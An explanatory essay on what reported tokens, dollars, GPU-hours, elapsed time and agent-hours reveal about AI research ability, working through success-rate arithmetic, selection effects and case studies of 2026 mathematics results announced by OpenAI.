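# Compute per result: what reported costs and hours say about AI research ability

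## What is counted: tokens, dollars, hours and agents

AI companies now regularly announce that one of their systems has produced research, such as a proof of an old conjecture or an attack on a cipher. They often report how much money, time or generated text the work took, or how many copies of the model ran together. It is natural to judge a system's ability by these figures, since one that settles an old problem cheaply or quickly looks like a good researcher.

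Two figures that OpenAI reported in 2026 show the difficulty. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the price of the text its model needed to solve ten long-open problems at about $2,000, with no time attached. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, from September, reports that OpenAI's system settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion in about 88 hours of clock time, with no price attached. On the order of 10,000 copies of the model were working at once in the group that found the proof. Readers can't tell from these two figures which result was harder to get or which model was better. What they can learn about the system from each figure depends on what its unit measures and how much of the work OpenAI counted.

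### What a model does when it reasons

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, units roughly the length of a short word or part of one, and it writes them one at a time. To produce each token, it performs a calculation using the text so far and its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training. Training a leading model takes weeks or months. Inference means using the trained model on a task, and inference compute is the computation this requires.

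A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. It splits the problem into steps, tries an approach, checks it and often drops it for another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this working a chain of thought. The model produces it token by token, just as it produces the answer. Customers pay for these tokens, though they may never see them. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning.

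Longer reasoning uses more compute because it produces more text. Developers can adjust how much a model reasons. The research group Epoch AI found that "extended thinking" multiplied the output of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, by 10 to 20. Later that year, an OpenAI team preparing a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad let it think for hours. Team member Sheryl Hsu described the gains as surprising in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

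A developer can also use compute to run many shorter attempts instead of one long one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls running many shorter attempts parallel scaling and running one long attempt serial scaling. A hundred attempts of 1,000 tokens generate as much text as one attempt of 100,000 tokens, but if the hundred run side by side, they finish in about a hundredth of the time.

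For research work, companies usually run the model as an agent. A scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, keeps its notes, and may start helper agents. The agent repeatedly writes a request to a tool, receives the result, and reads the exchange so far. It therefore often reads far more tokens (input) than it writes (output). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models agent work with 25 to 128 input tokens for every output token.

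### What each unit leaves out

Output tokens count the text a model generates, including its reasoning. They come closest to measuring how much work went into a result, but they don't account for model size, and a token from a large model can take a hundred times as much computation as one from a small model. Token counts also depend on how wordy a model is. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning from one version to a later one. A falling token count may therefore reflect terser reasoning. Researchers also differ in which tokens they count. McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning tokens together but exclude those of a separate model that graded answers, while OpenAI's count for the Navier–Stokes problem covers only output.

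Counting floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions a chip performs, takes account of model size. Epoch AI counts two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter used to produce that token (many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time). It adds operations for attention, the step in which the model uses earlier text, and these increase with the length of the text. Outsiders can seldom calculate the total for the best models because the companies do not publish their parameter counts.

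A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, working for one hour. Converting operations into GPU-hours requires the chip's actual speed, which is well below its advertised peak. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces a training example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, in which 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip come to 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That is about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or half the H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic.

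Inference is often less efficient than that, because the chip must also fetch the parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, one chip and short texts:

GPU-seconds per token = the larger of pN / (bB) and 2N / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can perform per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. pN / (bB) is the time spent reading the parameters, divided among the b requests, and 2N / C is the time spent on arithmetic. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes a second, with two bytes per parameter, the two times are equal at about 330 requests. With fewer requests, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, and each token uses more chip time. The GPU-hours for a single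 run are therefore a share of the time on machines that serve many requests at once, and that share depends on how busy the machines are.

Real systems perform worse than such formulas predict. When Epoch AI fitted its own, more detailed model to 111 test runs, its estimate for a rack of 72 chips dropped from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Cost also depends on the type of chip. At one serving speed, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens from the same model at $0.10 on a recent Nvidia chip and $0.44 on an H100.

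Dollars at list price are what a member of the public would pay for the tokens. Companies set separate rates for new input, output and cached input (text the system has recently processed and stored), which is usually steeply discounted. Some also charge for tools. A dollar figure therefore depends on the price list as much as on the work. For example, OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $25, $50 or $100, depending on the service tier.

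List price can also be far from what the computation costs the company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed figures for both for one day in 2025. It used an average of 226.75 machines with eight chips each, which cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, as The Decoder reported. At list price, that day's traffic would have brought in $562,027, more than six times as much. The company's real revenue was substantially lower, and its cost figure left out research and training, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive theoretical margins*.

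Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of a run to its result. It doesn't show how many copies of the model were running, and it depends on how fast the company served them. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol that runs at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for twice the price, with "no change in intelligence", according to the company's *Building abundant intelligence*. In fast mode, the same tokens take fewer hours and cost more dollars.

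Agent-hours count the working time of every copy of a model. One agent-hour is one copy working for one hour, so 100 agents over 50 hours make at most 5,000 agent-hours. The total is lower if some copies start late, stop early or sit idle while a program runs. Agent-hours don't account for the model's size or speed. They also differ from GPU-hours, because one chip can serve many agents and one large model can occupy many chips.

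### One invented run in every unit

Suppose that 50 copies of a model work on a problem for 20 hours and one of them finds a proof. Each copy spends half the time writing 50 tokens a second and the other half waiting for tools. The model has 100 billion active parameters. All the numbers in this example are made up, but the prices and chip speeds are realistic in size.

| Unit | Amount | What one must know to get it |
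|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 20 hours | When the run started and when the proof appeared |
| Agent-hours | At most 1,000 | The number of copies (50) |
| Output tokens | 90 million | Writing speed, and the share of time spent writing |
| List price, output only | $1,800 | The output rate ($20 per million) |
| List price, all tokens | $2,640 | 10 million new input tokens at $4 per million and 2 billion cached ones at $0.40 |
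| Floating-point operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Active parameters; two operations for each, over 100 million new tokens read or written |
| GPU-hours | About 110 | The chip's peak (10¹⁵ operations a second) and the share of it reached (5%) |
| Chip rental | About $220 | The rent ($2 per GPU-hour) |

A company could truthfully describe this run as 20 hours of work, 1,000 agent-hours, $2,640 or $220. The least certain step in the estimate is the 5% utilization. Low utilization is plausible because agents with long contexts keep a chip busy reading memory, but at 20% the run would need about 28 GPU-hours and cost $56. The operations row is also too low because it ignores attention.

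These units are only loosely related, as changing one assumption at a time shows. If the copies worked independently and ran one after another, the search could take up to 1,000 hours of clock time for the same tokens and dollars. If the model had ten times as many active parameters and the company kept its prices the same, the number of operations would rise tenfold, but the hours, tokens and list price would not change.

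### Which parts of the work a figure covers

Even a figure in a well-defined unit may cover only part of what it took to get a result. The work behind an announced result can have eight stages, though they overlap in practice.

1. Training the model. Companies almost never include this in the cost of a result, since one model serves many uses.
2. Choosing the problems. Experts may spend days looking for questions that are open, worth solving and within the system's likely reach.
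3. Failed attempts, both at the problem that the system solved and at others that it did not. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI gave no news of problems on which it had spent similar sums without a solution.
4. The successful run. This is the stage that a published figure is most likely to cover. The agents may also have run experiments or large calculations, which a count of tokens misses. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, argues that an ideal measure of spending would include them.
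5. Human guidance during the run, for example when staff pass a useful idea from one group of agents to another. It shows up in no count of tokens.
6. Checking. A model can produce a convincing argument with a hole in it, and for specialized mathematics "correctness is hard to establish without expert review", as OpenAI put it in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).
7. Formalization, which means rewriting the argument in a language that a computer can check.
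8. Writing up the result so that other people can follow it.

The $2,000 figure covers the tokens "needed to find solutions". Afterward, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized the arguments. The 88 hours likewise cover only the work up to the proof, and formalization took another 17 hours.

Formalizations in these announcements are usually written in Lean. A person or machine states a theorem in a Lean file, then proves it in steps small enough for a program to confirm that each one follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A step can be postponed by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean will flag the gap, which is why Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* mentions a "sorry" count of zero. A complete Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but a person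 still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one mathematicians were asking about. This usually takes much less time than refereeing the whole proof.

Stages 3 and 4 account for the largest differences between dollar figures. The cost of the successful run is what the laboratory spent on the attempt that produced the result. The cost of the whole effort is what it spent on all attempts at all the problems it tried, including failures. Dividing the cost of the whole effort by the number of problems solved gives the expected cost per solved problem.

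Suppose the laboratory in the invented example tried ten problems, made five attempts at each, spent $2,640 per attempt, and solved two problems with one successful attempt apiece. Each successful run cost $2,640, but the whole effort cost $132,000, so the expected cost per solved problem is $66,000. The success rate, the share of tries that ended in an accepted result, is 20% by problem and 4% by attempt.

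## What a cost per result can mean: the arithmetic

Suppose a laboratory picks 100 open problems and lets its system attempt each one once, spending at most $300 per attempt. The system solves three, after spending $100, $200 and $250. It spends the full $300 on each of the other 97 without solving any.

The laboratory in this invented trial could truthfully report very different costs per result. The three successful runs cost $183 each on average. The whole effort cost $29,650, which includes $550 for the successes and $29,100 for the 97 failures at $300 each. That is about $9,900 per solved problem, or 54 times the cost of an average successful run.

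Failures account for the gap. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, s the average cost of a successful attempt and f the average cost of a failed one. Each success comes with (1 − p)/p failures on average, so with one attempt per problem

expected cost per solved problem = s + f(1 − p)/p

In the trial, the system solved 3 of 100 problems, at an average cost of $183 per success and $300 per failure. Counting the failures, each success cost $183 + $300 × 97/3 = $9,883, of which $9,700 came from failures. If the system had solved 90 of the problems at the same average costs, the failures would have added only about $33 to the cost of each success.

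*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that writes Lean proofs. The service proved 94% of 2,012 benchmark entries, most of them exercises or program checks rather than open questions. Even with that success rate, only 58% of the bill went to runs that produced a proof. Another 15% went to earlier tries at entries that the service later proved, and 27% went to entries that it never proved.

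The fourth cost is that of repeating a result once someone knows that the system can reach it. The laboratory no longer has to pay for the 97 problems that produced no result. Suppose half of all fresh attempts at the $200 problem succeed, at an average cost of $200, and the other half fail at the $300 cap. An attempt then costs $250 on average, and the laboratory needs two on average, so it should expect to pay $500. That is more than the original run cost, because the original run succeeded on the first attempt, but it is about a twentieth of $9,900, because nobody has to search for a solvable problem. If only one fresh attempt in ten succeeded, repeating the result would cost about $2,900. The single success in the trial is compatible with either rate.

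Someone deciding whether to run the system on a new list of similar problems needs the $9,900 figure, not the $183. The $183 is also the wrong figure for someone who wants to confirm one of the proofs by running the system again, because they need the cost of repetition.

Repeated success matters more for routine work, which must go right every time, than for a theorem, which stays proved. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. It ranked them by cost per successful attempt and by total cost divided by the number of tasks that succeeded in all 20 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at about $0.13, but ranked third on the other measure. GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth place per successful attempt to second when all 20 trials had to succeed.

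### Repeated attempts at one problem

Now let the laboratory try a single problem until the system solves it. Let c be the average cost of an attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. Assume that the attempts are independent, so that a failure does not change the chances of the next attempt. Write E for the expected total cost. The laboratory pays c for one attempt. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the laboratory is back where it started, with E still to pay:

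E = c + (1 − p)E, and therefore E = c/p

If each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of success, the expected cost per success is $5,000. The mathematician Terence Tao gave this example in July 2025, in a Mastodon thread about how technologies mature. Tao wrote that people first ask who achieved something and later ask what resources each instance takes. Someone who heard only about the successful attempts would put the cost at $1,000. If an expert must also spend $200 worth of time judging each attempt, the expected cost per success rises to $1,200/0.2, or $6,000.

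In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) turned c/p into a formal measure of a model's efficiency. They estimate p by running the same prompt many times with the same settings, and c by multiplying the average token count by the price per token and adding any other charges. When p is zero, the measure is infinite because no amount of money will buy a solution from that model.

The $5,000 is an average, and actual bills vary widely around it. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

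chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. If many laboratories tried the same problem, about a fifth of them would solve it on the first attempt and could announce a cost of $1,000. About one in nine would still have no solution after ten attempts and $10,000.

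### When problems differ in difficulty

Both formulas assume a single value of p, but p varies between research problems. For some problems it may be zero, because the proof needs an idea that the system will not produce however often it runs. An average success rate does not show these differences. The table compares three invented sets of problems. The system solves 20% of the problems in each set when it attempts every problem once.

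| Attempts per problem | Solved, if every problem has a 20% chance | Solved, if the chances vary widely | Solved, if a fifth are certain and the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 20% |

In the middle set, the share of problems with a success chance below p is p^(1/4). About a third of the problems have a chance under 1%, and a tenth have a chance under 1 in 10,000. The system solves the easy problems quickly, so most later attempts go to problems where success is unlikely.

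*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this pattern. For any single problem with p above zero, the chance of having failed every time falls exponentially as attempts accumulate. Averaged over a set in which many problems have chances close to zero, it can fall much more slowly, as a power of k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the average as

share solved after k attempts = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

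where E now stands for the average over all the problems. For large k, the unsolved share is roughly proportional to 1/k^α, and α is smaller the more problems crowd near zero. In the middle column α is 1/4, so ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by a little under half.

Expected cost is misleading in the same way when it is calculated from an average success rate. With the average rate of 20%, c/p is $5,000 per problem for all three sets. In the set where a fifth of the problems are solved on every attempt, those problems cost $1,000 each and the rest are never solved, however much is spent. In the middle set, half the problems have an expected cost above $16,000, and a tenth have an expected cost above $10 million.

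Attempts at the same problem by the same model are also not fully independent in practice. The model's training is the same each time, so its attempts can fail for the same reason, and a run of failures is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. This matters if the laboratory in the 100-problem trial considers a second pass over the 97 unsolved problems. If each problem had a 3% chance of being solved, the laboratory could expect about three more solutions for roughly another $29,000. If the model cannot solve any of the 97, the second pass would produce no solutions and double the cost per solved problem to about $19,600.

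The same caution applies to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It calculates an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution from a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt. That figure is an average over one attempt at each of the 68 problems. Someone with $10,000 to spend on one particular problem might get a proof on the first attempt or never get one.

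### Why successful runs look cheap

A cap on spending limits what a success can cost. Under the $300 cap, a problem that would have taken the system $1,000 to solve counts as a failure and is left out of the average cost of successful runs. That average therefore underestimates what the problems cost to solve.

Raising the cap shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose the laboratory reruns its trial with a cap of $3,000. The system solves the same three problems at the same cost, and it also solves four more, for $600, $1,000, $1,900 and $2,500. The average successful run now costs $936 instead of $183. A reader who compared only these averages would conclude that the system had become five times less efficient, even though the system is the same and solved more than twice as many problems.

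*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a test of this kind, which Epoch AI ran on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With a cap of $50 per conjecture, the average success cost between $6 and $10 depending on the model, and the most expensive success cost $47. The best model on the full set solved 30% of the conjectures, at an average of $10 per success. If each of its failures used the whole $50, the total cost, including failures, was about $127 per solved conjecture.

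Running several copies of a model at once also lowers the apparent cost of a result if only the successful copy is counted. Suppose that a copy costs $10 an hour and has a 0.5% chance of finding a proof in any hour, however long it has already worked. One copy needs 200 hours on average and costs $2,000. Ten independent copies find the first proof in about 20 hours. If the laboratory stops the other nine at that moment, the successful copy has cost only $200, but the laboratory has still paid $2,000 for 200 agent-hours. With 100 copies, the successful copy would cost about $20, a hundredth of the cost with one copy, although the model and the $2,000 total would be the same.

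The total also depends on when the other nine copies stop after one finds a proof. If each worked for ten more hours, that would add $900. Ganguly and colleagues built a service that can run several independent searches on one problem and cancels the rest once a checker accepts the first proof. Their reported figures, however, come from one search at a time.

Even a total that includes the losing copies can leave out searches in which every copy failed. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report average costs for successful attempts and for all attempts by a simple proof-writing scaffold. On five Erdős problems, 82.5% of the scaffold's attempts succeeded. The average cost was $121 for successful attempts and $138 for all attempts. Dividing $138 by 0.825 gives about $167 per accepted proof. The difference is modest because most attempts succeeded.

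### Ability as a curve

The averages from the 100-problem trial leave out how much the system had spent when it solved each problem. The laboratory knows these amounts, so it can work out what a lower spending cap would have produced. The last row adds the rerun at $3,000.

| Cap per problem | Solved, out of 100 | Average successful run | Whole effort | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
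| $100 | 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $200 | 2 | $150 | $19,900 | $9,950 |
| $300 | 3 | $183 | $29,650 | $9,883 |
| $3,000 | 7 | $936 | $285,550 | $40,793 |

The first two columns form a curve of success rate against budget, which describes the system's ability on these problems much better than a single cost does. For example, raising the cap from $300 to $3,000 produced four more solutions, at about $64,000 each. Estimating success rates at lower caps from a longer run is only approximate, as Adamczewski notes, because agents that know their budget may work differently when it is smaller.

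Moalla and colleagues likewise treat the success rate of a single attempt as "a curve that grows with budget", because a system that can keep working has time to abandon one approach and try another. Tao argued more broadly in another July 2025 thread that AI capability is not "a singular quantity", though it is tempting to view it as one. What a tool can do varies by orders of magnitude with the resources and help it receives and how people report the results.

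Two systems' curves can also cross, so that the better system depends on the number of attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. On each attempt, one system has a 0.1%, 70% and 90% chance of solving them, and the other has a 5%, 10% and 25% chance. With one attempt per problem, the first system is expected to solve 53% of the problems and the second 13%. With 20 attempts the figures are 67% and 84%, and with 100 they are 70% and nearly 100%. The second system is therefore the better choice if attempts are cheap.

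A curve also applies only to the set of problems it was measured on. The 82.5% that Moalla and colleagues report is for five problems that another system had already solved. When they ran the same scaffold with a newer model on 236 problems listed as open, it settled eight, or about 3%. The main difference between the two sets is that an AI system was already known to be able to solve the first five problems.

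A single announced result supplies at most one point on such a curve, and the laboratory picks the point after seeing how the runs turned out. The announcement usually gives the budget at which the system solved one problem but not how many problems it tried at that budget, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Adamczewski makes this complaint about several announcements from 2026. Sometimes the budget is missing too. After AI companies reported gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organization could not validate how much compute the models had used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

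### What one famous success proves

One can object that the number of failures hardly matters when the success is spectacular. If a system proves a theorem that experts had failed to prove for decades, it has the ability, however many of its earlier attempts failed.

That is correct, and for some purposes it is enough. Mathematicians need a proof only once. If many people worked seriously on the problem, its difficulty is documented, so solving it is much stronger evidence than proving some obscure conjecture. The success establishes that p is above zero for that problem at some budget.

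A single success shows that the chance of success is above zero, but not how far above. A laboratory that spends $10 million on attempts costing $1,000 each can make 10,000 of them. Even if each independent attempt has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the laboratory has a 63% chance of at least one success. Similarly, a system with a 2% chance on each of 50 famous problems has a 64% chance of solving at least one, although nobody could say beforehand which one.

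Tao described this pattern in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Systematic sweeps of the Erdős problems were then solving perhaps 1% or 2% of the problems tried, while the public heard mainly about the successes. Tao expected that an AI would get lucky on some prestigious problem, and that mathematicians who then tried it on their own favorite problems would see the same 1% or 2% success rate. Those rates describe the models of early 2026. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem came six months later, and the rate for a current system could be much higher, though we can't tell from the proof alone how much higher.

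Disclosing even a few attempts would narrow the range. If a laboratory commits in advance to a single attempt and it succeeds, readers can be fairly confident that p was at least 5%, because a system with a lower chance would succeed less than 5% of the time. Three successes in 100, as in the invented trial, put the long-run success rate on similar problems between about 0.6% and 8.5%, with 95% confidence. The corresponding cost per solved problem is between about $3,500 and $48,000, so the $9,900 figure is a rough estimate.

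### Strong systems and easy problems

A low cost can mean that the system is strong or that the problem was easy for anyone who tried. Some open problems remain unsolved because hardly anyone has tried them. By March 2026, AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems, and Tao told Patel that almost all of them had basically no literature. Erdős had posed them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with some other published result. Finding such a combination is useful, but we can infer little from its low cost about what the system would need on a problem where specialists had already tried the obvious combinations.

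The same doubt applies to the conjectures in Adamczewski's test. They come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where anyone can propose entries. For 47% of the conjectures, the entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references, and Adamczewski thinks most of the conjectures have received little attention.

A problem can also be easy because its formal statement contains a mistake. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on formal statements of open conjectures and famous theorems, and it found short disproofs of several. One was of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. The Lean version had left out a hypothesis, so the system had disproved a different statement.

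Running other systems on the same problems with the same budget helps to separate the two explanations. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, whose organizers chose the problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, only the newest model tested solved any. This is evidence that the model is a real advance, since the older ones had the same chance at any easy problems on the list. In Adamczewski's main test, models from three companies solved 22%, 26% and 30% of the conjectures under the same $50 cap, so solving one of those conjectures for $10 does little to distinguish any of the three from the others.

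## Results announced with a small price

Most company announcements of AI research are like medical case reports, which describe what happened to one patient. A case report can establish that a treatment worked once, but doctors can't work out a cure rate from it because they don't know how many other patients had the same treatment and stayed ill. Several announcements from 2026 became known for a small number: $2,000, $1,000, 80 minutes, 31 million tokens. One of these numbers did not come from the company.

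### Ten results for about $2,000

The ten results OpenAI published around the start of August 2026 come from fields as different as group theory, coding theory and quantum complexity. OpenAI chose problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. Some of the results settle a question. For example, the model disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, according to which certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. Others improve a known bound, such as the limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions.

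OpenAI priced all the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, using the rates developers pay for Sol. Nearly every part of this one-sentence claim leaves something unspecified.

Readers disagreed about whether $2,000 was the price of all ten results or of each one. Willison read it as less than $2,000 per problem, which would allow up to $20,000 in all. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, a collection of expert comments, gives $2,000 as the price of all ten. The lower total fits OpenAI's wording better, since a "total number of tokens" for "these problems" most naturally means one number for the whole set.

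On that reading, the average cost is $200 per result, but one problem could have cost $1,500 and the other nine about $55 each. The average also counts a better bound on error-correcting codes and the disproof of a famous conjecture as equal amounts of research, which few mathematicians would accept.

The word "needed" is harder to interpret. It could cover only the ten successful attempts, or also earlier failed attempts at the same problems. Neither reading includes problems the model tried and never solved. OpenAI called the ten "a selection", so the model may also have solved others.

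The $2,000 is also an estimate, not an amount anyone paid. An internal version of Astra did the work, and it had no public price at the time, so OpenAI multiplied the number of tokens Astra used by a different model's price per token. OpenAI did not say whether that number includes the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote.

OpenAI did not report the hours or tokens spent on the later work on the manuscripts and Lean proofs, or on the model's account of how it found each result. Its staff took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, so someone presumably spent time checking them.

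At about the same time, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed a much broader standard. In a July 31 post for business customers, she argued that they should judge a model by "the cost of a successful outcome", including the time, retries, oversight and errors along the way. The $2,000 figure does not meet this standard because it includes no oversight, though it may include some retries.

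Senén Barro, who directs a research center on intelligent technologies at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared the figure to a lottery winner's account of the winning ticket. Someone who wins €20,000 with a €20 ticket seems to have made €19,980, but if that person bought €5,000 worth of tickets in total, the gain was only €15,000. Barro told Science Media Centre Spain that OpenAI had left out the time, people, computation and energy used in its unsuccessful attempts. Those include attempts at problems the model never solved and failed attempts at any it solved only after many tries.

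Barro also granted that a proof is no less valuable because others failed. Barro called the progress spectacular and considered the ten results a qualitative advance on earlier AI work in mathematics.

Ten correct answers to questions that specialists had left unanswered for a decade, in several unrelated fields, can't come from a system with negligible ability. The lottery comparison is misleading on this point, because every ticket has the same chance whoever buys it, and people would suspect something other than luck if one person won ten times. The comparison is right about cost, since the number of failures mainly affects what the next ten results would cost. At an average of $200 per problem tried, each result cost $2,000 if OpenAI tried 100 problems and $20,000 if it tried 1,000.

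Willison and Barro both asked for the prompts as well. Willison found OpenAI's disclosure decent overall, since the company had released the Lean files, a paper and the model's account of its thinking. But the prompts matter because an expert who suggests the right technique in one has already done part of the search without using any tokens. Barro noted that the prompts would also help outsiders judge how hard the problems were for a machine.

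The figure does support one fairly strong claim, that a successful search could be short on these ten problems, whatever happened on the others. Before 2026, one could reasonably have guessed that a machine would need an enormous search to settle a question of this kind, if it could settle one at all.

### How the unit distance result came to cost $1,000

Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The subtitle of Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model's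 proof as the first by AI that would likely have appeared in mathematics' top journal if humans had done it alone.

OpenAI's announcement did not include a cost or running time. The company said it had tested a general-purpose model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and that the model had produced a proof in this case. It did not say how many problems were in the collection or how the model did on the others. It published the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians and an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

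The price came from a separate source, Latent Space's newsletter item *OpenAI GPT-next disproves 80 year old Erdős planar unit distance problem* (2026), which has "for under $1000" in its headline. The body text is more tentative, describing the result as "speculated to be GPT 5.6 running for <32 hours or <$1000". It doesn't name anyone who speculated this or give a calculation.

Later reports repeated the guess with more certainty. AI Productivity's *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* described it as the model's reported "compute bill", cited the newsletter for the result, and called the cost "the real story". *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026), from the energy policy research group EPRINC, replaced the two upper limits with approximate figures of about 32 hours of compute and roughly $1,000. It stated these figures as facts and advised policymakers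 to expect faster breakthroughs and to secure the electricity supply.

The two numbers are consistent. A model that writes 50 tokens a second for 32 hours produces about 5.8 million tokens, which would cost about $1,040 at $180 per million, the output price listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro*. Whoever first speculated may have derived one number from the other this way. If so, the dollar figure is not independent evidence for the hours, which have no known source.

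*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026), written for mathematicians nine days after the announcement, estimates the cost of the reasoning. The abridged version runs to about 120 pages. Rybin assumed that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, which gives 2,400 pages, or at most 1 to 2 million tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the highest raw price that Rybin knew of, 2 million tokens would cost $100. At $270 per million, which Rybin gave as the price of GPT-5.5 Pro, they would cost $540.

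The page count is reliable because anyone can check it. The conversion to tokens implies about 420 to 830 tokens a page, which is reasonable for ordinary prose. Mathematical formulas can take more because a model writes them in markup, but this is unlikely to change the answer by more than a factor of two or three.

The factor of 20 is a guess, because OpenAI said the published reasoning was abridged but did not disclose how much it had cut. Rybin called the $100 an upper bound, but only the price in the calculation is a maximum. The estimated cost is proportional to the factor, so if OpenAI had cut the reasoning to a hundredth of its length, the same method would give five times the cost.

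The price is also uncertain, because the model was unreleased. Even for GPT-5.5 Pro, Rybin's figure of $270 is 50% above the standard rate of $180, probably because of a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* lists an output price of 1.5 times the normal rate for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens. The problem itself needs only a short prompt, so the surcharge would apply only if the model had to reread its earlier work.

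GPT-5.5 Pro can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so 2 million tokens would take at least 16 responses, and the model might well have had to reread earlier responses to build on them. Rybin's calculation leaves out the charge for that rereading. An internal model may have had different limits, in which case neither the surcharge nor the rereading would matter.

The table repeats Rybin's calculation with other values for the two weakest assumptions. It uses the upper figure for tokens per page throughout.

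| Full reasoning compared with the published version | Tokens | Cost at $50 per million | At $180 | At $270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as long | 0.5 million | $25 | $90 | $135 |
| 20 times as long (Rybin's assumption) | 2 million | $100 | $360 | $540 |
| 100 times as long | 10 million | $500 | $1,800 | $2,700 |

The estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of about ten in either direction, provided that the published pages cover the whole run, which they may not. Rybin suspected that products such as GPT-5.5 Pro run between 5 and 100 copies of a model in parallel and combine their work. If OpenAI's model did the same and the published pages follow only one line of reasoning, the token count leaves out the other copies. A high price per token may already include them, which is one reason to prefer $180 to $50. OpenAI said it had not built a system around the model to search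 through proof strategies, which makes a huge hidden search less likely.

At $270 per million tokens, a run of this kind would have cost $100,000 only if the full reasoning were about 3,700 times as long as the published version. So the successful run was probably cheap, and "under $1,000" may well be correct. But that figure is still based on a guess, and it covers one run on one problem from a collection of unknown size. OpenAI later reran the model on this problem with varying amounts of compute, and those reruns are better evidence of its reliability than any estimate of what the first success cost.

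The same note shows how easily such sums go wrong. Rybin priced a more elaborate search by multiplying $1.80 of reasoning by 10 parallel copies, by 20 for ten rounds of writing and checking, and by 10 research directions. The note gives the total as $360, but the product is $3,600.

### Eighty minutes for Erdős problem 1196

Some announcements give a time instead of a price. The best known concerns Erdős problem 1196, which is about primitive sets, meaning sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over its members n. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are very large, the score can't be much more than 1.

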